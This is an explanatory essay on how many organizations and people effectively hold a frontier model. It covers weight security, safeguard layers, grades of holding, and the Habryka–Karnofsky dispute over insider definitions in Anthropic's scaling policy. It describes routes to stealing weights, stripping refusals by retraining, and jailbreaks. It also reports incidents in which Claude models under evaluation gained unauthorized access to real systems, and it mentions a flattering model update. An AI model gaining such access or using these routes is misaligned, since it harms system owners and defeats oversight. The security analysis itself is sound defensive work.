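# How many organizations and people effectively hold a frontier AI model

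## What it means to hold a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Many frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer does not publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) and most people can use the model only through a service. Organizations other than the developer may also store copies of the weights, own rights to them, or use the model with fewer safeguards than the public gets. The number of parties that hold the model therefore depends on which of these arrangements one counts.

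For example, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to individuals and organizations it has vetted. For now, these are certain US organizations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

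The reasons for counting holders partly conflict. Each additional copy gives thieves another target, and RAND (2024), an American research organization that studied how to protect weights, treats keeping all copies on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other defences. Each additional party with fewer safeguards is another possible route to misuse. But if a model gives its users a large advantage in, say, hacking, a very short list of holders is also worrying because it concentrates power. A count would also help show whether it is honest to call a model "closed", which a customer or legislator will probably take to mean that only one company has it. Regulators already ask for some of this information. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, a voluntary way to comply with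 its AI Act, asks developers to keep a registry of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish an account of how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". But the European registry is internal, and the account published in California need not list the holders.

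### Weights and how a model runs on them

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its architecture determines which numbers the machine multiplies and adds, and in what order. The weights are the numbers themselves, which training adjusts little by little until the predictions are good. California's legislators, in text reproduced by AGORA, similarly describe a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

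A model's weights are numbers stored in large files. Llama 3.1 405B, which its developer Meta lets anyone download, has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes at one byte. To serve the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialized chips. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for this work, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-byte version needs 11 of them. The longest inputs take up another 123 gigabytes of working memory, which raises the number to 12. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of about $25,000 per chip, so 12 chips cost about $300,000 before servers and electricity.

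When a user's message arrives over the network, software splits it into tokens (pieces of words). The chips run the tokens through the weights to produce one new token, and the process repeats with that token added until the answer is complete. The user receives only text, while the weights stay where they are. A busy service runs many groups of chips side by side, each with its own copy of the weights, so a single holder can have many copies.

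Very few people need to see the weight files to use a model. RAND notes that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can give its staff an interface that lets them work with the model but makes the files hard to copy.

### Why a stolen copy is valuable, and why nobody can recall it

RAND argues for guarding a model's weights ahead of its other components because weights cost far more to produce than to run. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, large amounts of data, and techniques that the developer may have worked out for itself. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights independently has to assemble all of these again, while a thief with the files needs only the architecture and the computing power to run them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's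 Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, the reported price of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures and both costs have surely changed since, but the gap is so wide that the argument does not depend on the exact values.

The architecture is a weaker barrier to a thief than the hardware. It is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. The Llama figures give a rough idea of the hardware needed, though a current closed model may well need more, and Solaiman and colleagues found no public hosting costs for the two closed models they examined. A company or a government could pay for hardware on that scale, and a thief could also rent the machines.

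The theft is also permanent. A developer can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own service. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

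Casper and colleagues write about weights that developers gave away. Their reasoning also applies to stolen weights, because the files work without any connection to the developer and every copy is as good as the original. The police might arrest a thief and seize a disk, but nobody could show that no other copy existed. RAND had already counted one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two.

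### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, so any copy includes them, even a stolen one. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of chemistry.

Other safeguards are separate software and procedures around the model, and Fable 5.1's protection against hacking requests shows how they work. First a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a conversation, screens all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second AI model, the classifier, then examines the flagged conversations, and its verdict combined with the probe's decides whether the system blocks them. On most interfaces a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which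 answers instead. The predecessor, Fable 5, had a similar arrangement, which according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also caught certain requests in biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, the training of a rival model on Fable's answers. (Successful distillation yields an imitation. The imitator still does not have the weights.)

The outer layer makes a large difference. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for flaws in a stripped-down test version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but Anthropic found that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers kept redirecting the work to Opus 4.8. Developers can also watch for misuse, check who their customers are and close accounts, but only if they control the service.

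Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its outer safeguards, which Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable. Removing the refusals built into the weights takes more work because it requires further training on suitable examples, but the same researchers conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. This training costs far less than the original run. Built-in refusals are therefore best thought of as a delay for anyone who has a copy, perhaps a short one for a skilled team.

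Developers themselves also make versions without refusals, mainly for testing. Anthropic calls its own "helpful-only" and describes it as a version from the training process without any safeguards. It also gives outside evaluators versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A helpful-only version is easy to confuse with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. But in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 turned down malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and the company tested a helpful-only variant of it separately. So "no safeguards" can't include refusals and probably refers to the outer layer. If so, Mythos 5.1 is the public model with some or all of its outer safeguards off, while the helpful-only version has different weights because it lacks training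 that would have changed them.

### Four grades of holding

Having a model is thus a matter of degree. Solaiman and colleagues draw a related distinction for published models between release, which is whether a developer makes a component available, and access, which is whether a given person can do anything with it. In their account, access depends on resources such as chips and money, on technical usability (skill, interfaces, the ability to retrain), and on whether the model is useful for the person's purpose, for example in their language. A security analyst with a password to Mythos 5.1 but no copy of the weights can do far more than a student who has stolen a frontier model's weights and has only a laptop to run them on.

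For counting purposes it helps to distinguish four grades of holding. The examples all concern an invented developer, Alder.

Possessing a model means having a readable copy of its weights under one's own control. Alder has such a copy, and so does Kestrel, an aircraft maker. Alder gave Kestrel the encrypted files and the decryption key to use on Kestrel's own servers.

Custody means running machines that store or use the weights, without permission to read or copy the weights. For example, Brightwater owns the data center from which Alder serves its customers. Brightwater stores the encrypted weights on its disks, and its contract forbids its staff to open them.

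A licence is a contractual right to the model or its weights, whether or not the holder has received a copy. Corvane, a drug company, has paid for the right to receive the weights if Alder goes bankrupt, so it has a licence but currently no copy.

Unrestricted use means being able to query the model without some or all of the safeguards that apply to the public. For example, a hospital group's nine-person security team queries Alder's model over the internet with the hacking classifier off, so it can test the hospitals' own software.

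| Grade | Read the weights | Copy them | Run the model offline | Retrain it | Query without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough chips | Yes | Yes; built-in refusals need retraining first |
| Custody | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Licence | Only after delivery, if the contract allows | Only after delivery, if the contract allows | Only after delivery, if the contract allows | If the contract allows | If the contract allows |
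| Unrestricted use | No | No | No | Only if the developer offers it as a service | Yes, for the safeguards that the developer has lifted |

The grades cannot be ranked in a single order. Brightwater is closer to the files than the hospital team is, but gets less out of the model. An organization can also hold a model in several ways at once. For example, a cloud company could host a model and also have a licence to it.

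Custody is the hardest grade to pin down because the table describes it by what people are permitted to do, which reveals little about what a determined employee could do. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk, but the chips need the unencrypted numbers to calculate. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted even while in use, is meant to prevent a machine's operator from reading what the machine is processing. RAND includes it, "when available", only from the fourth of its five security levels, the one that should stop most operations by the world's leading state-backed hackers. Without confidential computing, the distinction between custody and possession depends largely on contracts and on trust in the operator's staff. Security specialists disagree about whether such staff count as insiders.

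Organizations and people also need separate counts. Kestrel is one organization that possesses the weights, but perhaps five of its engineers have authorized access, meaning permission to read, copy or work directly with them. The rest of its workforce has no authorized access.

Ordinary paying users of a public service are not holders. A subscriber to Fable 5.1 receives text under the full public safeguards, and the service can monitor, limit or cut off requests. The same is true of a company that builds a product on the service, however much it pays. Users who find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, are harder to classify. They briefly get something like unrestricted use, but the developer hasn't granted it and can block the method once it notices, so it seems right to leave them out of the count.

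Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, is harder to classify. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on the company's Enterprise plan. Those customers benefit from the less restricted model but cannot query it themselves. Since unrestricted use means being able to query the model, they are not counted either, though they would be if the product passed more of what they typed to the model.

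## Three views of who counts as a holder

People who write about the security and misuse of frontier models use three definitions of who holds one, called here the permission view, the reach view and the use view. The permission view is the narrowest and counts only people with authorized access to the weights. The reach view is wider and counts everyone who can physically reach or administer the machines that process the weights, whatever their contracts forbid. The use view counts everyone with unrestricted use of the model, since a model does harm only when somebody runs it.

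The choice of view makes a large difference even for a small developer. In the example of the invented company Alder, suppose that 200 technicians at Brightwater, which owns Alder's data center, can access the servers.

| Who | Permission view | Reach view | Use view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's five engineers, who have the files and the key | Holders | Holders | Holders |
| Brightwater's 200 technicians, who run the servers but may not open the files | Not holders | Holders | Not holders |
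| The hospital group's nine analysts, who query the model with the hacking classifier off | Not holders | Not holders | Holders |
| Corvane, which has a licence but no copy yet | Not a holder | Not a holder | Not a holder |

Five people outside Alder's staff hold the model under the permission view, 205 under the reach view and 14 under the use view.

Hardly anyone defends these views as theories of who holds a model. The writers who come closest were arguing about who might steal a model or do damage with it, so attributing a view to them takes some interpretation.

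### Authorized access

One practical argument for the permission view is that a developer can count the people who have permission. It grants permission to named people, records the grant and can withdraw it. Nobody keeps a comparable list of people who could get at a machine if they tried. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for keeping its list short. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Nobody would have standing high-level access, and an employee who needed the weights would get temporary permission after giving a reason, using a hardware key and obtaining approval. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 a second employee had to approve each request. The company also limited how fast data could leave sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes of weights would take longer and be easier to notice.

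Where such controls work, a person without permission has to defeat several barriers to get a copy. It seems odd to say that she already has one, just as it would be odd to say that a bank's cleaner holds the bank's gold because she might break into the vault.

The permission view needs a rule about when to count. If all access is temporary, there may be nobody with live permission at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, although many people could get it on Monday. It is more useful to count everyone who can request access and expect to get it.

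A more serious objection is that thieves do not ask for permission. This is where the reach view starts.

### Habryka's argument for counting everyone within reach

The best case for the reach view came from a dispute over one promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models past certain danger thresholds. The package would make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees.

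Anthropic did not promise to stop state programs that targeted it specifically, or about ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks on unknown software flaws. In a footnote to the words "internal employees", it also limited its promise of robust controls to basic insider risk, which it defined as coming from someone without access to systems that process model weights. The promise did not cover sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have persistent access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. Before May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The promise therefore protects against less as more people fit the definition of a sophisticated insider.

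In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was breaking the promise. The argument of Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has roughly this form:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. This includes espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because none of the exceptions applies to them.
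3. Copies of the weights run in many of these companies' ordinary data centers.
4. If a senior executive at one of them gave the order, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines with the weights on them.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
6. Therefore Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise.

For the second step, Habryka read "insiders" as people who work at Anthropic, as did everyone he had talked to about the policy. He also thought the exception for about ten highly capable groups did not apply, since the theft he described would need neither a state's backing nor a newly discovered flaw. If the exception included Amazon and Google, it would be hard to limit it to ten groups.

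Habryka inferred the third step from the many regions in which the cloud companies sell Claude. This step is the best supported, because Anthropic's inventory of February 2026 lists its main commercial models on all three companies' services. The fourth and fifth steps are an outsider's judgments. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras on every machine or access logs that the host could not alter. A team with an executive's backing might edit the logs, or redirect the network traffic that sets up a new server so that the weights went to a different machine. The team could then copy that machine's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on making this harder, but Habryka noted that most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centers.

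He did not think a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He thought the scandal would be about as large as Volkswagen's over faked emissions tests. In a postscript, he worried about Microsoft, whose deal to host Claude had become public that day. He understood its data centers to be less secure than the other two companies', so weaker attackers might succeed there, but he was "really not confident" of this. He did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he minded that its written commitment did not seem to match what it was doing.

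Habryka was describing an attack surface and never claimed that a data center technician "holds" Claude, but his reasoning supports the reach view. Security policies exist because some people will do things they don't have permission to do, so a list of the people with permission leaves out many who are worth worrying about. If a company can take a copy whenever its management decides to, it will lack one only as long as its management chooses not to take it.

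### Anthropic's replies and the two head counts

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied on the forum that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deployed models, including the cloud. He wrote that it had made no exceptions and agreed that exceptions would have been a violation, but he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. If so, he wrote, Anthropic was in compliance. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added a few comments off the record.

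This answer differs from the first, but the two are compatible because Anthropic could apply the same controls in every data center without intending them to stop a sophisticated insider.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also pointed to the May update and said the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. He had looked up "insider risk" and found a page by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support a broader reading of "insider". People with authorized access seemed to him a natural category wherever they worked. He argued that securing a model against any of them is hard for similar reasons, and that trying has limited extra benefit because a company already has selfish reasons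 to keep the group contained and vetted. His main concern at that level of capability was a lone terrorist or a small group, and he thought security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

Habryka answered that this reading had absurd results. Under it, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing companies, ask them not to use the weights, and still comply with its policy, because the recipients would count as high-level insiders. He estimated that the definition he took Karnofsky to be proposing covered something like 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100 from reading the policy. He gave no breakdown of either number, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies supplied figures to check them against.

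Karnofsky disagreed with the larger number. He thought that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and that the partners did not have thousands of people with authorized access to the weights. He gave no total. If Habryka's 50 to 100 covers only Anthropic's staff, Karnofsky's claim implies a total of fewer than 200, though neither man proposed that figure.

They turned out to be counting different people. Habryka meant everyone with physical or digital access to the machines, because the footnote was about access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he admitted that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded that way. So 2,000 to 3,000 is an estimate for the reach view, while Karnofsky's smaller, unstated number is for the permission view.

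Karnofsky also made the best argument for the permission view, which is that having authorized access differs from being able to steal the weights, because a company can have very good protection against people with authorized access, or very little. He guessed that people who could only log in to the machines holding the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, though he was not confident of that. Another commenter supported him with the example of Amazon. Its server design is meant to prevent any employee, however senior, from reading a customer's data, and an outside security firm had examined the company's claims and found no gaps. Habryka still disagreed, because attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and he thought a mildly sophisticated team would be enough.

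By the end the two were closer. Karnofsky wrote that he regarded partners' employees with physical access but no authorization as attackers whom the ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop. He had the impression that it did stop them, though he had not followed all the details of how Anthropic vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that the standard stopped them. Their remaining disagreement was a factual one about data center security, which neither could settle in public. It was also somewhat uncertain whether any cloud executives had authorized access.

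Habryka had the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached its definition of insider risk to the phrase "internal employees", and in the changelog that Karnofsky cited, it justified the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. (A commenter who searched RAND's report on securing weights found that it, too, almost always mentions employees when it discusses insiders.) The larger head count of 2,000 to 3,000 is much weaker evidence, because Habryka's scenario requires an executive's order and a skilled team, so most of those people could probably not take the weights alone. Late in the exchange, he estimated that hundreds of people, perhaps only tens, had both opportunity and motive.

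### What Anthropic's policy says about insiders now

Habryka had suggested three changes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for the large cloud companies, a different word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or at least a definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy without making any of these changes. It removed the list of attackers and the footnote because it had concluded that detailed lists of controls were too rigid.

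Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, does not define "insider" or discuss the staff of cloud hosts. It also no longer includes the older requirement to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the security standard. The nearest replacement requires the company's responsible scaling officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

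The word "insiders" still appears in Anthropic's recommendations. One is that, once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up, every frontier developer should show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees and contractors, up to and including the chief executive, which suggests that "insiders" means people who work for the developer, as Habryka had assumed. Elsewhere Anthropic also counts AI systems as insiders, which nobody in the 2025 exchange had considered.

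In one recommendation, Anthropic writes that if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, the companies subject to it would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Google, which hosts Claude and competes with it, might then no longer count as a threat. But no such regime exists, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

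Anthropic kept its definition of sophisticated insiders after replacing its old policy. In its February 2026 risk report, it defined them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. It again left them out of the threats ASL-3 covers, but for a different reason. In May 2025 it had said that the dangers did not warrant protection against such people. Now it said that defending against them required more investment in security than it had yet made. The second explanation is more worrying because it does not depend on the insiders being harmless.

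### Unrestricted use

The permission and reach views both concern who might have a copy of the model. The use view concerns who could do damage with it. That can include someone who has no copy but has a password to a less restricted model.

Anthropic reasoned similarly when it narrowed its promise in May 2025. The chemical and biological scenarios behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people with access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request, more likely than theft to give them that access. On this reasoning, protecting the model's files does little good if many people can get dangerous answers without them.

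Events in 2026 give the view some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar case with Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. None of these incidents required anyone to steal a model. But the models did the damage themselves while legitimate evaluators were using them, so the incidents show that risk can come from using a model, but not that the people with unrestricted use are dangerous.

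A case involving contractors better illustrates the use view. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which help prepare training data, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for querying models directly. They used it to access models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights. The contractors, whom Anthropic had never chosen as holders, would briefly count as holders of a frontier model on the use view but not on the permission view.

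The lapse in that article's title is larger. Contractors' conversations ran without the biological filters, apparently through the same gap that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes as lasting eleven months before Anthropic noticed. If so, a large group of contractors had unrestricted use in at least one field for most of a year, and the developer did not know. A count of authorized people would be easier to keep accurate than a count of people with unrestricted use.

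Writers on models that companies keep to themselves make narrower claims than the use view. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. A person could accept this and still say that only the developer has the model.

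AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) is a commentary on the most capable internal models, which only a developer's own staff can use. Anthropic now has such a model. It said in its August 2026 report that it had no current plans to release a stronger model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The commentary warns mainly that foreign adversaries will steal such models and that the models will prove untrustworthy, through sabotage or by themselves. It compares AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which are subject to oversight even if they sell nothing to the public. In one of its examples of weak security, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models in July 2025, though not necessarily their weights. That example fits the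 use view, but the commentary does not conclude that users are holders.

Anthropic's current recommendation on insiders probably comes closest to the full use view. Anthropic recommends that developers take account of internal tools that are less restricted than their public products, which means treating a colleague with unrestricted use as a possible danger whether or not she can copy a file. But the full use view also requires the premise that a model's holders are whoever can do harm with it, which none of these writers states. A good reason to resist that premise is that developers can end use. Anthropic contained the contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, which no developer could do with a stolen copy.

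### Where the views part

Four disagreements remain, and a count has to take a position on each.

1. Whether hosting is holding. On the reach view it is. On the permission view it depends on whether the developer has authorized anyone at the host, and on the use view hosting alone counts for nothing. The gap is much wider for people than for organizations. If one person each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft has authorized access, all three companies are on the permission view's list too, while the number of people could still differ by thousands. Better evidence on whether a host's staff can extract readable weights would narrow the gap.

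2. Whether a licence is holding. None of the three views includes a company like Corvane, which cannot yet read, run or leak anything. Supporters of the permission view may have to think again, though. If they count an employee who can request access next week, it is not obvious why they should leave out a company whose contract entitles it to the files next year. The main difference is that the company's right may depend on an event, such as a bankruptcy, that never happens.

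3. Whether use without safeguards is holding. Those who associate holding with control will say no, because the developer can cut the user off. Those who associate it with harm will say yes, but they then have to explain why a vetted user is more dangerous than an ordinary one. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided "equivalent levels of assurance". If the substitutes really are equivalent, the reason for counting these users mostly disappears. The contractor incidents are a reason to doubt that they always are.

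4. Whether the number matters at all. Habryka thought that the difference between 100 people and 3,000 was a huge difference in what a company had to defend. Karnofsky agreed that keeping the number of authorized people no larger than necessary is part of good security, but his point that protection against them can be very good or very poor means that a long list behind strong controls may be safer than a short one behind weak controls. A commenter on Habryka's post went further and suggested that poor security might even be good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, a company has less reason to spend $100 billion on training it, and outsiders can use the stolen weights to check whether it threatens them. He called this a terrible substitute for proper audits, and it would also put the model in the hands of whoever stole it. Still, he was right that a lower number is not automatically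 better. The total also hides large differences between holders, since an executive who can order a theft and a technician who would need that executive's help each add one to it.

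## The developer's own staff

A developer possesses its own model, but most of its employees do not. Some have authorized access to the weights, and a larger number may have unrestricted use of the model. An outsider has to estimate the size of either group from the company's total headcount.

### Headcounts

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), a Turkish news report that cites regulatory filings. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) gives the same figure. At the end of 2024 the company had fewer than 1,000.

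OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Both numbers come from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and Reuters could not confirm them. If OpenAI hired at a steady pace, it had about 6,500 employees by September.

Alphabet reports headcount only for the whole group, so no equivalent filing exists for its Google DeepMind division. The laboratory's headcount alone would also be too low as an upper limit, because other parts of Google run the machines and products that use its models.

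These totals greatly overestimate how many people hold the model, since they include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. Technical employees make up 56% of Anthropic's workforce, down from 61% a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026), an article about the company's own study of its staff. That 56% is about 3,000 people. But some technical employees, such as an engineer who maintains the billing system, have no obvious need for the weights.

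Anthropic has added more than 4,300 people in less than two years, and each vacancy is an opportunity to plant an insider. When the company filed for its stock market listing, it warned that attackers might take jobs under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. RAND includes planted candidates, extortion and bribery in its list of ways to steal weights. Bribery may have become harder because, by one estimate that TRT Haber reports, about 96% of Anthropic's employees held more than $1 million in its shares when trading began in November 2026. Wealth does not protect anyone from extortion, though, and money is probably not the main motive of a spy planted by a government.

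### How access controls narrow the number

The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving access only to people who need it and only for as long as they need it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) treats this as the first line of defence and applies it to buildings and computing clusters as well as software. It also describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to what and how they use it, partly to find permissions to revoke.

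Least privilege alone may not shorten the list much, because many people can argue that they need the weights. The second of RAND's five security levels restricts access to relevant employees, but these include the model's full development team. It also allows researchers to make copies that nobody tracks centrally, provided every copy meets the security requirements. RAND does not expect this level to protect against insiders.

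The third level, which aims to stop criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, has numerical limits:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a channel that restricts how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- At most 20 may make copies.

Everyone's access lapses unless somebody renews it. At least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

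Most other work goes through interfaces that let people use the weights without reading them. The simplest accepts text and returns text. A researcher who wants to retrain the model needs more, so RAND suggests two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the result from its final layer. The other takes a correction to that result and works backwards to show how the input should change. Neither reveals the weights, but such interfaces are easy to get wrong. For example, if a function looks up a single weight, someone could write a program that calls it for every weight in the model.

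RAND also suggests letting researchers run any code they like but restricting the output. A server might release at most 400 kilobytes an hour, which is 3.5 gigabytes a year, or about a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. A looser version allows up to 50 researchers one gigabyte a month each. At that rate, a thief acting alone would need 83 years to take a terabyte.

But she might not need all of it. A copy with less precise numbers can still work well, and even part of a model might be dangerous, so RAND advises assuming the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller. On that assumption, one person would need about eight years, and five people working together would need 20 months. By then the model would probably be well behind the frontier. All 50 researchers could do it in two months, but a conspiracy of that size seems very unlikely.

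Researchers who need to examine the weights freely can do so on the isolated network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND considers this promising but more expensive than the alternatives and hard to scale. The burden would fall heavily on people who debug models or study how they work internally, because much of their usual software requires full access to the weights.

RAND made these recommendations in 2024 and was not describing any company's practice. Anthropic has since reported several similar controls, but knowing the procedure doesn't tell us how many employees can use it. Shah and colleagues also recommend building interfaces for ordinary development work so that fewer people can reach the weights on their own. They recommend confidential computing too, but warn that using it in training requires bigger changes to the infrastructure and makes models harder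 to debug. It is therefore easier to keep the weights from employees who serve a finished model than from those training it.

### How short the list should be

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to model weights. Some were adamant that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

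The case for the low tens is that a company can vet and monitor 20 people much more closely than 500, and each extra person is somebody else to bribe or threaten. The main argument against it is that building a frontier model takes a lot of people. Shah and colleagues write that the work involves many teams, which "results in many people with access to the model weights". They give no number, and they present this broad access as a problem for least privilege to reduce. Their statement is good evidence that many people have access by default, but it doesn't show that a developer needs to give access to so many.

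Part of the dispute depends on what counts as access. Twenty people may be enough even at a large company if access means being able to copy the weights and take them, but 20 would hardly cover the research teams at a company with 3,000 technical employees if it means any direct work on the weights. RAND draws a similar distinction, and only its limit on copying is in the low tens. RAND also thinks that better interfaces would greatly reduce the trade-off between security and productivity.

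That solution depends partly on limiting outgoing data, which the experts also debated heatedly. Some considered such limits an extremely useful precaution that would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. If the critics are right, letting 100 people run their own code on the weights is riskier than RAND's scheme implies, and the case for a very short list is stronger.

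If a second person must approve all access to the weights, and the rule has no loopholes, no employee can reach them alone, however many can request access. But a dishonest employee might persuade a busy colleague to approve a false request, so it still makes sense to count everyone who can request access.

### Staff use of unreleased and less restricted models

Far more employees use a model than can read its weights. Anthropic's research, engineering, sales and operations teams all use Claude, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026), an article on the company's amended filing. In April 2026, the value of this use at customer prices exceeded the company's monthly personnel spending, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. Financial Express reports that non-technical employees' sessions with coding agents rose from two a month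 in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026.

These figures show how much employees use Claude, but not which versions they use or which safeguards apply. A sales representative who builds a dashboard with the public version has the same access as a customer and is not a holder.

Some employees also get to use models before the public does. Buck and Anders give two examples of long delays in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. They think competition has since shortened these delays. Buck guesses that the private information inside an AI company is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Companies also restrict some information to particular teams, so working at a developer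 does not guarantee access to everything it has.

If an unreleased model already runs behind the classifiers intended for the public, employees who try it get only what customers will get later. Without the classifiers, they have unrestricted use. Some employees must have unrestricted use so that they can build the classifiers and measure what the model can do without them.

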